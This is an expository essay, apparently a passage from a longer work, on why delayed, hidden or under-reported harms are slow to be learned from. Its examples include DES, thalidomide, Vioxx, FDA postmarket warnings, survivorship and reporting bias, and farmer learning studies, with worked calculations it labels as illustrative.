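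In 1966, Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston recorded its first case of vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. By 1969, doctors there had treated seven young women with the disease and knew of an eighth patient elsewhere. In *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971) compared these eight patients with 32 women without the cancer. They matched each patient with four women born in the same hospital within five days of her, and asked all the mothers about drugs, smoking, X-rays and earlier miscarriages. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken the drug DES while pregnant. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ruled out its use in pregnancy that year.

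Later studies put the risk of this cancer at about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters, with an average age at diagnosis of 19. The 1971 paper mentions a Boston maternity hospital that had treated 675 patients with DES. If half of their babies were girls, there was only a 29 percent chance that at least one of these daughters would develop the cancer. (This calculation and later ones without a named source are worked examples.) Doctors noticed the eight cases because the disease was otherwise almost unknown at that age.

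Evidence about whether DES worked arrived much sooner. In the early 1950s, four clinical trials found no sign that it did, according to *Adverse Outcomes in Women Exposed to Diethylstilbestrol* (2011). Its use then declined, though Herbst writes that it probably remained heavy in the 1960s. One of the trials, in Chicago, had tested healthy pregnant women, while the Boston research in favour of DES had followed women at high risk, so a doctor with a high-risk patient had some reason to discount the Chicago result. A drug that doesn't work isn't worth any risk, so testing a product's benefits promptly can protect people from a harm that nobody has discovered yet.

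### How exposure builds up

Suppose the number of people who have ever taken a new food supplement doubles every six months, and the harm it causes takes three years to appear. The number of users doubles six times in three years, so it has grown 64-fold (2⁶) by the time the earliest users fall ill. Of every 64 people who have taken the supplement by then, 63 started during those three years.

If the number of users grows at a continuous rate of g per year and the delay is D years, it grows during the delay by a factor of

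e^(gD).

Doubling every six months corresponds to a g of about 1.39. The delay D is the H years before the harm occurs plus the R years before somebody recognises it and tells others, so the growth factor is e^(gH) × e^(gR). If doctors need another year to trace the illness to the supplement, the number of users quadruples again, to 256 times the original figure. The same happens if the maker learns of the illness first and keeps quiet for a year. People can do little about H once a product is in use, but they can shorten R, and every six months cut from R halves the number of people exposed.

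For DES, H was about 19 years on average. R was at least five years, from the hospital's first case in 1966 to the study's publication in 1971. R may have been longer, because daughters of the first women to take the drug turned 19 in about 1960.

Growth also determines how many people will be harmed after the first case appears. Suppose the supplement eventually harms 1 user in 1,000. We should expect the first case when 1,000 people have reached the three-year mark. By then 64,000 people have taken it, so about 63 more will be harmed. If the harm is ten times rarer, we should expect the first case when 10,000 people have reached three years and 640,000 have taken the supplement, so about 63 more will still be harmed. If observers need eight cases before they suspect anything, as in Boston, the expected total is 8 × 64, or 512.

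Banning the supplement on the day of the first case would not prevent any of the other 63. The warning could still help those users if it led doctors to examine them. Herbst reports that doctors have cured the DES cancers they found early, while those found late have usually been fatal. The registry he and a colleague set up in 1971 has since collected more than 700 cases of this type of cancer, about two thirds of them in women known to have been exposed to DES.

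### Why the harm rate looks too low

When a product is spreading quickly, most of its users started recently, and a delayed harm has not had time to appear in them. Dividing the number of people harmed by the number of users therefore underestimates the rate of harm. Statisticians call such data censored, because observation ends before the harm could have appeared.

Suppose the supplement harms nobody in the first year after they take it, 1 percent of the original users in the second year, 3 percent in the third and 6 percent in the fourth, for a total of 10 percent. The number of new users quadruples every year.

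| When they took it | Users | Years of follow-up | Harmed so far | Harmed eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years ago | 1,000 | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 years ago | 4,000 | 3 | 160 | 400 |
| 2 years ago | 16,000 | 2 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 1 year ago | 64,000 | 1 | 0 | 6,400 |
| Total | 85,000 | | 420 | 8,500 |

So far, 420 of 85,000 users have fallen ill, or 0.5 percent, which is a twentieth of the eventual rate. Dividing by years of use instead helps only a little. The users have taken the supplement for a combined total of 112,000 years, so the rate is 0.375 percent per year, or 1.5 percent over four years. This is still far too low, because most of those years were early ones, when the supplement does little harm.

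The remedy is to calculate the risk separately for each year of follow-up, using only people who have been followed for that long and were still well when the year began.

- In the first year, none of 85,000 users fell ill.
- In the second, 210 of 21,000 did, or 1 percent.
- In the third, 150 of 4,950 did, or 3.03 percent.
- In the fourth, 60 of 960 did, or 6.25 percent.

The chance of staying well for all four years is 1 × 0.99 × 0.9697 × 0.9375, or 0.90, which gives the correct eventual rate of 10 percent.

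The estimate for the fourth year depends entirely on the 1,000 earliest users. They may be healthier or more careful than later users, and the maker may have changed the recipe since. Having so few long-term users also weakens the evidence when no harm has been reported. If 64,000 people have taken a product without any reported harm, but only 1,000 of them took it at least three years ago, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk of a harm that takes three years to appear at 3 in 1,000, not 3 in 64,000.

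No correction can reveal what happens after the longest follow-up. Most women with DES-related cancer were diagnosed before 30, but the oldest so far was 62. White, Weir and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, counted 112 cases at ages 60 to 64 among women born between 1947 and 1971, when doctors were prescribing DES, compared with about 62 cases expected from the rate among women born earlier. The evidence is weak, since there was no excess at ages 55 to 59 and chance could explain much of the rest. The researchers also knew the women's birth years but not which of their mothers had taken DES, which could hide much of any real effect. The total harm from DES is still uncertain half a century after the 1971 study.

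### Safety warnings after approval

New drugs now go through far more testing than DES did, but the trials are still short. The Hospitalist reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Even if no patient has a serious reaction, such a trial can't rule out one that affects 3 in 1,000 patients during those months, and it provides no direct evidence about a harm that takes a year to appear.

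HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* (2017) summarises a study by Downing and colleagues that tracked all 222 new drugs and biological products the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Follow-up ended in February 2017. After approval, 32 percent of the products had at least one new safety event. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. Among the affected products, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

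Only three products were withdrawn, and nearly all stayed on the market with better information about their risks, so these figures don't mean that a third of the approvals were mistakes. The 4.2 years combine H and R, so they don't show how long the harms took to develop. A drug might injure patients in their first week of treatment, and the FDA might still need years to receive enough reports and decide what to do.

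The median may also be too low, because it leaves out warnings the FDA had not yet issued when the study ended. An earlier study, summarised in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, found that only half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. It also estimated a 20 percent chance that a drug would receive such a warning or leave the market within 25 years. The earlier study counted fewer kinds of event, so the two medians are not strictly comparable.

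Censoring complicates comparisons over time too. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found that, by the end of 2024, the FDA had taken safety-related action on 23.2 percent of 560 products approved from 2001 to 2019. This is lower than Downing's 32 percent, but products approved in 2019 had been on the market for only about five years. It is fairer to compare products at the same age. The study treats March 2008 as the date when a law strengthening safety monitoring took effect. Within five years of approval, the FDA had acted on 20.7 percent of products approved before that date and 14.4 percent of those approved later, a difference that chance could explain.

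The median time to the FDA's first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8 among products on which it acted within five years. This may mean the agency now recognises early problems sooner, but Doernberg and colleagues found no clear change in timing when they considered all products and adjusted for their characteristics.

The FDA grants some drugs accelerated approval before the evidence of benefit is complete. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 69 percent of them, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions added to the ordinary warnings on the label, which Downing's study didn't count. Six drugs received new boxed warnings, and two left the market for safety reasons.

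### What delay costs someone who keeps choosing

Delay looks much less serious in one branch of computer science. Researchers there judge a learner by its regret, the difference between what it earned and what the best single option would have earned if used from the start. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) studies a learner that has to keep choosing while earlier results are still pending. Its example is a website that must show ads to new visitors before it knows whether the previous ones clicked.

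In the simplest problems, called stochastic, each option's results vary by chance, but the odds never change and one result doesn't affect another. A method designed for immediate results then still works. The learner stores the results for each option in a queue and feeds them to the method one at a time. It doesn't matter which visitor a result came from, because all results for the same ad are equally informative. If the method calls for an ad whose queue is empty, the website keeps showing that ad until a result arrives. Joulani and colleagues prove that the delay adds at most

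Δ₁G₁ + Δ₂G₂ + …

to the expected regret. Here Δ is how much less an option earns on average than the best one, and G is the largest number of its results that are outstanding at any one time, on average.

Suppose a website chooses between two ads with payoffs between 0 and 1. One ad earns 0.1 less per visitor than the other, and each result arrives 1,000 visitors late. The delay adds at most 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 to the regret, however long the website runs. For one standard method, the paper's upper limit on regret after 100,000 visitors rises from about 920 to about 1,020. The average loss per visitor, including the part caused by the delay, still shrinks towards zero as more visitors arrive.

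Delay increases regret more when the options' payoffs can change in any way over time. For a method whose regret grows with the square root of the number of choices, a constant delay of 99 choices makes the upper limit on regret ten times as high. This is because the learner runs 100 copies of the method in turn, and each copy learns from only one choice in 100. Joulani and colleagues believe that this difference between the two kinds of problem is real, but in most cases they can't prove that no better method exists.

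The reassuring result depends on assumptions that delayed harms often break. G counts choices, not years. With a three-year delay, 63 of every 64 choices to take the food supplement have no results yet, however many people have taken it. The extra loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of users until user growth slows, rather than staying fixed and becoming negligible.

The queue also works only if good and bad results take equally long to arrive. With DES, parents and doctors saw a healthy baby within months, but the cancer took about 19 years to appear, so the early results were much too favourable.

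If a maker replaces its product every year and the harm takes three years to appear, the version that caused the harm will no longer be on sale when the harm is seen. Evidence of the harm helps new buyers only if the current version has the same fault. Regulators who banned the old version would protect nobody, even though their evidence was correct.

Regret is added up over all choices, so many good choices later can outweigh an early loss. That suits a website because the early losses and later gains go to the same business. A woman who had taken DES could not undo her daughter's exposure by choosing differently afterwards. Later patients benefited from what doctors learned, but the early patients had already been harmed.

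### When a short delay helps

Delay can also improve decisions. In Cao and Hirshleifer's Result 1, seeing what a safe option paid (0.9 or 1.1) made people slightly worse at judging a risky one (0 or 2.1). The only change in their Result 2 is that people learn what the safe option paid one person later.

Suppose the first person has a discouraging signal about the risky option, chooses the safe one and gets 1.1. If everyone else could see this payoff at once, they would copy the choice. If the second person can't see it yet, she expects the safe option to yield 1 on average and follows her own signal. The third person sees the first payoff and can also infer the second person's signal from her choice. The group therefore learns a second private signal because of the delay.

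The first three rows of the table apply the paper's formulas to these numbers, and the last two extend the example.

| Payoffs people can see | When they see them | How often the crowd ends up choosing correctly | Average payoff in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 71% | 1.257 |
| safe option only | at once | 69% | 1.236 |
| safe option only | one person later | 71% | 1.259 |
| both options | at once | 89% | 1.433 |
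| both options | one person later | 94% | 1.489 |

When people can see only the safe option's payoff, delaying that observation by one person removes the harm caused by immediate observation. The result is only 0.0016, or about an eighth of a percent, better than when people see no payoffs. People choose correctly just as often as they do without seeing payoffs, but their mistakes lose them slightly less. This gain is proportional to how far the safe option's payoff can differ from 1, so it disappears as that difference shrinks to zero.

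The benefit is larger when people can see both payoffs, because the second person is more likely to try the risky option and so reveal what it pays. But nearly every feature of the example favours delay. Everybody has private evidence worth revealing, a single trial settles what an option pays, and the percentages describe only people who choose long after the results are known. When both payoffs are visible, a delay of one person produces the whole benefit. A delay of 1,000 people leaves long-run accuracy at 94 percent, but almost 1,000 people have to choose without knowing what the risky option pays.

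The first people to choose DES had little private evidence for their choices to reveal. A doctor in 1950 might have had an opinion about whether the drug prevented miscarriages, but no doctor had a patient whose daughter was old enough to have developed the cancer.

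## What if a harm is hidden, misattributed or never reported?

The daughters of women who took DES grew up, and doctors could then see the cancer. Some harms stay latent however long people wait. Nothing may have triggered the fault yet, or the harm may look like an ordinary event. It may fall on someone other than the person who made the choice, or the person who knows about it may not tell. (As before, calculations without a named source are worked examples, and their figures are invented.)

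### Faults that nothing has triggered

Many twentieth-century programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so 1900 and 2000 both became 00. Suppose a payroll program with this flaw ran every day for 20 years, or about 7,300 days, without failing. The rule of three would put the upper limit on its daily failure rate at about 1 in 2,400. But the program was certain to fail on 1 January 2000 unless somebody repaired it first.

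The rule of three doesn't work here because none of those days tested the flaw. Each clean use is weak evidence against a rare harm that could occur at any time, but a dormant fault cannot appear until its trigger occurs. Until then, a clean run is equally probable with or without the fault, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and even a million clean runs don't change the odds that the fault exists.

People can still learn from each other's results if some of them trigger a hidden fault before others do. A bank calculating 30-year mortgages in 1970 would have had to handle dates in 2000, and could have warned a payroll office about the fault. Engineers can also look for the fault by reading the code to see how it stores dates.

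Security holes are harder to judge because the harm is usually triggered by someone looking for one, so years without trouble are little evidence of future safety. A hole may cause no trouble for ten years because no attacker has found it, then lead to thousands of break-ins in a week once somebody does.

### Thalidomide and Vioxx

Other harms are visible, but nobody connects them with their cause. People find the connection harder to make when the same event often happens without that cause.

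Many women took thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, for morning sickness. Thousands of their babies were born with severely shortened or missing limbs, a defect that was otherwise very rare. In 1961 two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney, independently linked the defect to the drug. Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck introduced in 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common among the older people who take painkillers for arthritis. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after a trial in which more people had heart attacks and strokes on Vioxx than on a placebo.

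Let b be the background risk, the chance that someone suffers the event anyway, and a the extra risk from the drug. Among users who suffer the event, the drug is responsible for a share

a/(a + b).

The table applies this to three imaginary drugs. The first resembles thalidomide and the second resembles Vioxx.

| Background risk (b) | Extra risk from the drug (a) | Share of users' cases that the drug caused | Cases expected among 200 users if the drug is harmless | Cases expected if it is harmful |
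|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5 | 99.995% | 0.002 | 40 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 2 | 2.2 |

A doctor with 200 patients on the first drug would become suspicious after only a case or two. With the second drug, she would see four heart attacks on average instead of two. But she would see four or more 14 percent of the time with a harmless drug, and two or fewer 24 percent of the time with the harmful one. She can't tell from her own patients whether the drug is harmful. Neither can a patient whose uncle had a heart attack while taking it, since such stories would circulate even if the drug were safe.

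Pooling makes the difference visible. If researchers compare n users with n similar people who don't take the drug, they expect na extra cases among the users. Chance typically shifts the difference between the groups by about √[n(2b + a)], so the ratio of signal to noise is

a√n / √(2b + a).

For the second drug, this ratio is 0.8 with 200 people in each group and 8 with 20,000. A study has an 80 percent chance of detecting the harm by the usual statistical standard when the ratio is about 2.8. Reaching that ratio takes about 2,400 people in each group for the second drug and 165,000 for the third.

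A larger harm can be harder to notice than a smaller one. If a million people took the second drug for a year, it would cause 10,000 heart attacks, yet every doctor who prescribed it might see nothing unusual. The first drug could come under suspicion after harming a handful of babies in one hospital, but only if somebody asked what the mothers took. Thalidomide was on sale for four years before Lenz and McBride warned about it.

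Researchers also need the right comparison. In an earlier trial, patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on another painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen might be protecting the heart. The trial could not rule that out because it had no placebo group.

### When somebody else bears the harm

In the models of word of mouth, people ask earlier users how things went for them. If the harm falls on others, those users can honestly report that all went well.

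For much of the twentieth century, oil companies added lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking. A driver who asked other drivers would have heard that it worked. But people nearby breathed in the lead from the exhaust, and it could damage children's developing brains.

Suppose exhaust from leaded petrol spreads evenly through a city of 100,000 people. A family of four then bears one part in 25,000 of the harm from its own car. If the family switches to unleaded petrol, the parents won't notice any improvement in their children's health. Comparing families doesn't help, because children whose parents use unleaded petrol breathe the same air as everyone else. The health of the two groups differs so little that the comparison has a likelihood ratio of practically 1, however many families take part. Researchers would have to compare cities that use different petrol, or the same city before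 and after it switches.

Better information might not change people's choices. A driver who knows what leaded petrol does still gets a smoother engine, while others suffer nearly all the damage. When Banerjee and Fudenberg prove that a population reaches the efficient outcome, they mean the outcome that is best for the people choosing. A town could reach that outcome while harming its neighbours.

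### When the person who knows doesn't tell

Sometimes a person who knows about a harm has a reason to keep quiet. The article *Why are there deadly drugs?* describes documented incidents in which drug companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported to regulators. Its example is the diet drug dexfenfluramine, which was known to cause dangerously high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs.

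Information can also go missing without deceit. The same article cites an assessment of clinical trial reports in six leading medical journals. In 27 percent of the reports, the researchers gave no information about severe adverse events, and in 47 percent they didn't say whether any patients had withdrawn because of one. A doctor who reads such a report may assume from the missing information that the treatment is safe.

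Sellers often know more than their customers about whether a purchase was worthwhile. Economists used to divide goods into ordinary goods such as petrol, which buyers already know, search goods such as clothes, which they can inspect beforehand, and experience goods such as wine, which they can judge after trying them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods such as repairs, whose quality buyers can't judge even after use.

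*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes two ways economists have since used the term. In one, customers can see how well a repair or treatment worked but don't know whether they needed it. In the other, judging the quality is expensive even after purchase, as with organic food or tuna caught without harming dolphins. Shoppers can't taste how tuna was caught, so they can't learn it from other shoppers either.

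*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a car that needs only an engine adjustment. If the garage replaces the whole engine instead, the customer gets back a car that runs and can't tell the difference. A garage that does this to everybody has customers as satisfied as an honest garage's, so a customer's satisfaction is no evidence of which kind of garage he used (its likelihood ratio is 1). Word of mouth can expose a garage that does too little, because the car still won't run and the customer can tell his friends, but it can't expose one that does unnecessary work.

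As with Vioxx, a pooled comparison can reveal what individual customers can't see. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study that found the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. If doctors' families have the right number of operations, a quarter of everyone else's are unnecessary, although no patient can tell whether hers was one of them. But doctors may be healthier than average, or too reluctant to have surgery, so a quarter is only a rough guess.

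Sellers don't always behave better when buyers can see their failures. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter ran a market experiment with 936 participants, in which buyers could see whether a treatment had solved their problem. Making sellers liable for treatments that didn't work greatly improved the results. Letting buyers recognise sellers who had served them before had little effect, and competition lowered prices but didn't stop sellers from providing inadequate treatment. Buyers knew only their own history with each seller, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if they had also heard from one another.

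### Why successes are easier to find

The harms discussed so far are hard to see in any single case. Learning can also fail when each failure is obvious but fewer people hear about failures than about successes.

Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) examines what managers can learn by studying other companies. Managers mostly see survivors, because failed companies close, and books and the business press focus on successful ones. Risky practices can then seem to improve performance even if they make no difference on average.

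Suppose 100 careful companies each earn 5 percent. Another 100 companies follow a bold strategy. Half of them earn 15 percent, and the other half lose 5 percent and close. Both strategies earn 5 percent on average, but among the companies still in business, the bold ones earn three times as much as the careful ones. Even if half of the losing companies had stayed open, the surviving bold companies would average 8.3 percent. This error of judging a practice only by those who survived it is called survivorship bias.

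An observer who knew that 100 bold companies had started could see that 50 were missing and correct for them. According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business account of Denrell's work (2004), psychological biases stop people from making such corrections, and people misjudge failed companies even when they know as much about them as about successful ones. Managers who took bad risks also tend to lose their jobs, according to the same account. Ambitious juniors then copy the risks taken by those at the top, without seeing how often the same risks ended a career.

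People who are still around may also keep quiet about their failures. *Social Transmission Bias and Investor Behavior* (Han, Hirshleifer and Walden, 2018) models investors who talk more about their gains than their losses to listeners who don't fully allow for this. An investor with return R mentions it with probability βR + γ, where β measures how much a higher return raises that probability and γ is the probability when the return is zero. The higher the reported return, the more likely the listener is to switch to the speaker's strategy.

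Suppose a safe fund always returns 5 percent, and a risky fund is equally likely to gain 25 percent or lose 20 percent. The risky fund's average return is 2.5 percent. Investors mention a return R, written as a decimal, with probability R + 0.3, and a listener who hears it switches with probability 0.5R + 0.2.

- Owners of the safe fund mention their return 35 percent of the time, and listeners hear the truth.
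- Owners of the risky fund mention a gain 55 percent of the time and a loss 10 percent of the time, so the average return that listeners hear about is 18 percent.

When an owner of the risky fund meets an owner of the safe fund, one of them has the chance to speak and may convert the other. The chance of conversion is 9.4 percent if the possible speaker owns the risky fund and 7.9 percent if he owns the safe one, so the risky fund spreads even though it earns half as much. This happens because the chance of conversion is the product of two probabilities, and that product contains a term in the square of the return, R². The average of R² rises with the spread of returns, so a volatile strategy gains converts even if its average return is no higher.

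In the full model, listeners also pay extra attention to extreme returns, which helps investments with a small chance of a very large gain. Han and colleagues cite evidence that members of a social network for investors contacted other traders more often when their own recent returns were good. The formulas cover only moderate returns. An investor who has lost everything may not mention it, and listeners would then hear only about gains.

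### Correcting for missing failures

How much harm does reporting bias do if listeners know about it? In the earlier boiler example, 20 percent of the good model and 60 percent of the bad one break down in a winter. Suppose every owner whose boiler worked talks about it, but only a tenth of those whose boiler broke down do.

Out of 1,000 owners of the bad model, 400 then report a working boiler and 60 report a breakdown. Breakdowns make up 13 percent of the reports, which is lower than even the good model's true rate. Listeners who take the reports at face value will decide that the bad model is good. If they know the reporting rates, they can correct for this by counting each breakdown report ten times. The 60 reports then represent 600 breakdowns against 400 working boilers, which gives the bad model's true breakdown rate of 60 percent.

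The table shows what different listeners conclude after hearing these 100 reports, starting from even odds.

| How often listeners think owners report breakdowns, compared with successes | Breakdown rate they estimate | Their odds after 100 reports |
|---|---|---|
| equally often | 13% | about 10²⁰ to 1 that the boiler is good |
| a quarter as often | 37% | 12 to 1 that it is good |
| a tenth as often (correct) | 60% | about 130,000 to 1 that it is bad |

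Listeners who don't correct for missing reports are almost certain of the wrong answer, and more reports make them more certain. Those who correct too little also get it wrong, while those who correct fully get it right but need about three times as many reports as they would if owners always reported, because the missing reports of breakdowns would have been the most informative.

Listeners who know who owns the boiler can learn from silence. In this example only owners whose boiler broke down keep quiet, so silence is as informative as a complaint. Zhao (2026), in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, proves similar results for people who see some of their predecessors' choices but not how those choices turned out. When some choices are more likely to be shown than others, people who know how likely each is to be shown can give less weight to the over-represented ones. They can also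 sometimes tell from a missing entry what somebody chose. A population that makes these corrections can eventually learn the right choice if private signals are strong enough to overturn any wrong belief.

But people have to know the rates. Zhao shows that in some cases any error about them, however small, prevents learning. If people believe that every purchase is displayed when a few are missing, they treat a gap in the record as proof that somebody decided not to buy, and later buyers keep drawing the same false conclusion. The boiler listeners knew far less about reporting rates than the people in Zhao's model.

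### Who buys, and who is disappointed

Online reviews have a further bias, because earlier reviews influence who buys a product and so who reviews it next. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Reviews*, call this the selection effect. In their example, a poor product still suits the taste of half the public. If people think the product is good, everybody buys it and half the reviews are positive, but if they think it is poor, only those whose taste it suits buy it, and all the reviews are positive.

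Customers can allow for this if they can see every past review and purchase decision in order, because they can then work out what each reviewer believed when buying. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that these customers learn the product's quality, provided some people would buy it even when its reputation was very bad. If everyone stopped buying, no new reviews would arrive to correct a mistaken bad reputation.

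Most websites show only a summary, such as the share of positive reviews. Customers can learn a product's quality from that share if the range possible for a good product doesn't overlap with the range possible for a poor one. If a good product gets between 70 and 90 percent positive reviews, depending on who buys it, and a poor one gets between 40 and 65, customers can eventually tell which is which. If the poor one can get up to 80 percent, a share of 75 percent could belong to either. The problem is probably worse for niche products, since Chen, Li and Talluri (2019), in *Reviews and Self-selection Bias with Operational Implications*, find that buyers' self-selection raises ratings most for those products.

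Selection can also make reviews too negative. In Kondor and Ujhelyi's *Social learning with subjective communication and self-selection* (2005), buyers have unusually high expectations, rather than unusual tastes as in Acemoglu and colleagues' example. Suppose a new product is a quarter of a point better than the old one, and people's estimates of its quality are spread evenly from half a point too low to half a point too high. Everyone who thinks it is better than the old one buys it. Two thirds of these buyers have overestimated it, so they are disappointed and tell their friends so, although they made the right choice. In the main version of the model, such messages drive out inferior products, but they also put people off better ones unless the improvement is large.

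All these reviewers know how satisfied they are soon after buying. If a product contains a latent harm, even a complete and honest record of their reviews can't reveal it.

### Drug reactions that doctors don't report

Medicine offers some of the best measurements of how often people report harm. After a drug goes on sale, regulators rely partly on doctors and patients to report suspected reactions. Hazell and Shakir's review *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) collected 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for reactions and checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94 percent of the reactions had not been reported.

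Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in some settings. In general practice, the median share that went unreported was 80 percent for more serious reactions and 95 percent for all reactions, but in hospitals it was still 95 percent for the more serious ones. In the 19 studies that looked at a specific serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was 85 percent. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada had 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away, over six years, and only 4 percent of them were reported to the national monitoring programme.

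Low reporting weakens a clean record. If people report a share r of failures, the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3/(rn).

When 94 percent of reactions go unreported, the share reported, r, is 0.06. If 3,000 patients have no reported reaction, the upper limit on the risk is then 1 in 60, not 1 in 1,000. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 1,000 would take 50,000 patients with no reported reaction.

Regulators can't reliably correct for missing reports by multiplying the ones they receive by a standard factor, because the share of reactions that go unreported varies too much. In the middle half of the studies, that share ranged from 82 to 98 percent, so a hundred reports could represent about 560 reactions or 5,000. Reporting rates also differ from place to place. At one Australian centre, doctors had submitted reports for 72 percent of patients with severe skin reactions to drugs, many times the Canadian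 rate for toxic epidermal necrolysis.

Comparing two drugs by their reported reactions is more reliable if doctors report reactions to both at the same rate, because the missing share then cancels out. Changes in reports over time are harder to interpret. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, the number of serious reactions reported to the FDA rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times as fast as prescriptions. Drugs may have been doing more harm, or doctors may have become more willing to report it.

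*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review which found that under-reporting was strongly related to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. A doctor has to suspect that a drug caused a reaction before she can report it. She is more likely to suspect a drug when a patient's skin peels than when a 70-year-old has a heart attack, so reports are probably least complete for harms like the heart attacks caused by Vioxx. The 94 percent figure may even be too low, since it covers only reactions that the researchers recognised.

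### When nobody is left to report

When a failure kills a user, the neighbours can still learn from it if they survive, because they find the body and ask what happened.

Suppose many villages adopt a practice that has a 1 percent chance each year of wiping out the whole village. After 100 years, about 37 percent of the villages are still there, and none of them has been harmed by the practice. Villagers who visit only other surviving villages will find nothing but good results, and they can discover the danger only by looking at the ruins of the villages that were wiped out.

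If there is only one village, its people can't find the ruins of others, and their own records won't show a disaster that kills everyone for as long as anyone is alive to read them. Philosophers disagree about whether such a record is evidence that the risk is low. Villagers who treat their survival as one of two possible outcomes can count it as evidence, since 100 years without a disaster are 0.37 times as probable with a yearly risk of 1 percent as with no risk. Others might argue that only survivors can ask the question, and that survivors would find the same record whatever the risk. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, so the record would not be evidence either way. On either view, nobody in the village can learn from the disaster itself, so any warning has to come from other evidence, such as a smaller-scale test.

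## What do field studies and experiments show about learning from results?

The boiler buyers and gardeners are invented, but researchers have also studied how real people learn from results, mostly in farming and health. These people learned readily when results were common and easy to connect to a choice, and much less well otherwise. (As before, calculations without a named source are worked examples with invented figures.)

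### Pineapples in Ghana

In the 1990s, farmers in southern Ghana began growing pineapples for export to Europe. *Learning About a New Technology* (Conley and Udry, 2008) covers three villages where the share of farmers growing the crop rose from less than 10 percent in 1990 to more than 46 percent in 1997. The villagers disagreed about how much fertiliser pineapples needed.

Pineapples have no strong season there, so farmers planted at different times, and a farmer about to apply fertiliser could already know how a neighbour's crop had done. Interviewers visited 180 households about every six weeks for two years. They asked each farmer whether he had ever gone to seven randomly chosen others for advice about his farm. The median farmer had two such contacts. Conley and Udry counted a contact's harvest as good news if it earned more than was usual for nearby plots with similar fertiliser use,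 and as bad news if it earned less.

There was enough data to follow 107 fertiliser decisions by 47 farmers. A typical farmer had a 13 percent chance of starting or giving up fertiliser from one planting to the next. That chance was 59 percentage points higher if he had seen one standard deviation more bad news about the amount he was using. After good news, farmers moved towards the amount their contact had used, whether that was more or less than their own. One standard deviation more good news about higher amounts went with an extra 4 cedis' worth of fertiliser per plant, more than the median user applied in total. Only farmers who had taken up pineapples in 1994 or later clearly responded, and they responded to the results of experienced growers, not of other beginners.

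Neighbours might also change their fertiliser use together because they get the same rain. Conley and Udry allowed for this by comparing each farmer with others whose plots were close by. They also tried the method on the labour farmers put into maize and cassava, which the villagers had grown for decades and had little left to learn about. As expected, they found no evidence of learning. But when they counted everyone with a nearby plot as a contact, farmers seemed to be learning about maize and cassava too. Researchers who hadn't asked who talked to whom could have mistaken shared growing conditions for learning.

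Learning from results didn't always improve choices. Conley and Udry believe the best amount of fertiliser was much higher than most of these farmers used. About a quarter of the farmers moved towards it after hearing of good results from high amounts, and their profits grew by an average of 122 cedis per plant. About as many cut their fertiliser after a contact did surprisingly well with little, probably by luck, and their profits grew by only 62 cedis.

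When the researchers returned several years later, nearly all the pineapple farmers used some fertiliser. They may have learned to do so from each other. But exporters, who had given no advice during the survey, had since begun signing contracts with farmers and may also have contributed to the change.

Conley and Udry's study covers only people who had already chosen to grow pineapples, and they may learn from others more readily than people who had not. Farmers elsewhere can also behave differently. Conley and Udry cite an experiment in western Kenya in which Duflo, Kremer and Robinson told a random group of farmers how profitable fertiliser was. Information from neighbours or from the farmers' own experience had very little effect on how much fertiliser they used.

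### Seaweed in Indonesia

Pineapple growers knew how much fertiliser they had used, but many seaweed farmers in Indonesia's Nusa Penida district didn't know the size of the pods they planted. Pods are pieces cut from the last harvest, which farmers tie to lines in shallow water and harvest about five weeks later. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) reports a survey of 489 of these farmers, who had grown seaweed for an average of 18 years. Nearly all could state the distance between their lines, but 86 percent couldn't say how big their pods were.

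Hanna and colleagues explain this with a model in which paying attention takes effort. A farmer who thinks pod size is unimportant cuts pods of many sizes but doesn't keep track of them, so he can't use the harvest to learn which sizes grow better. A good harvest is about equally probable for him whether large or small pods are better, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Because he never sees the evidence that would make him pay attention, another 18 years of farming wouldn't help.

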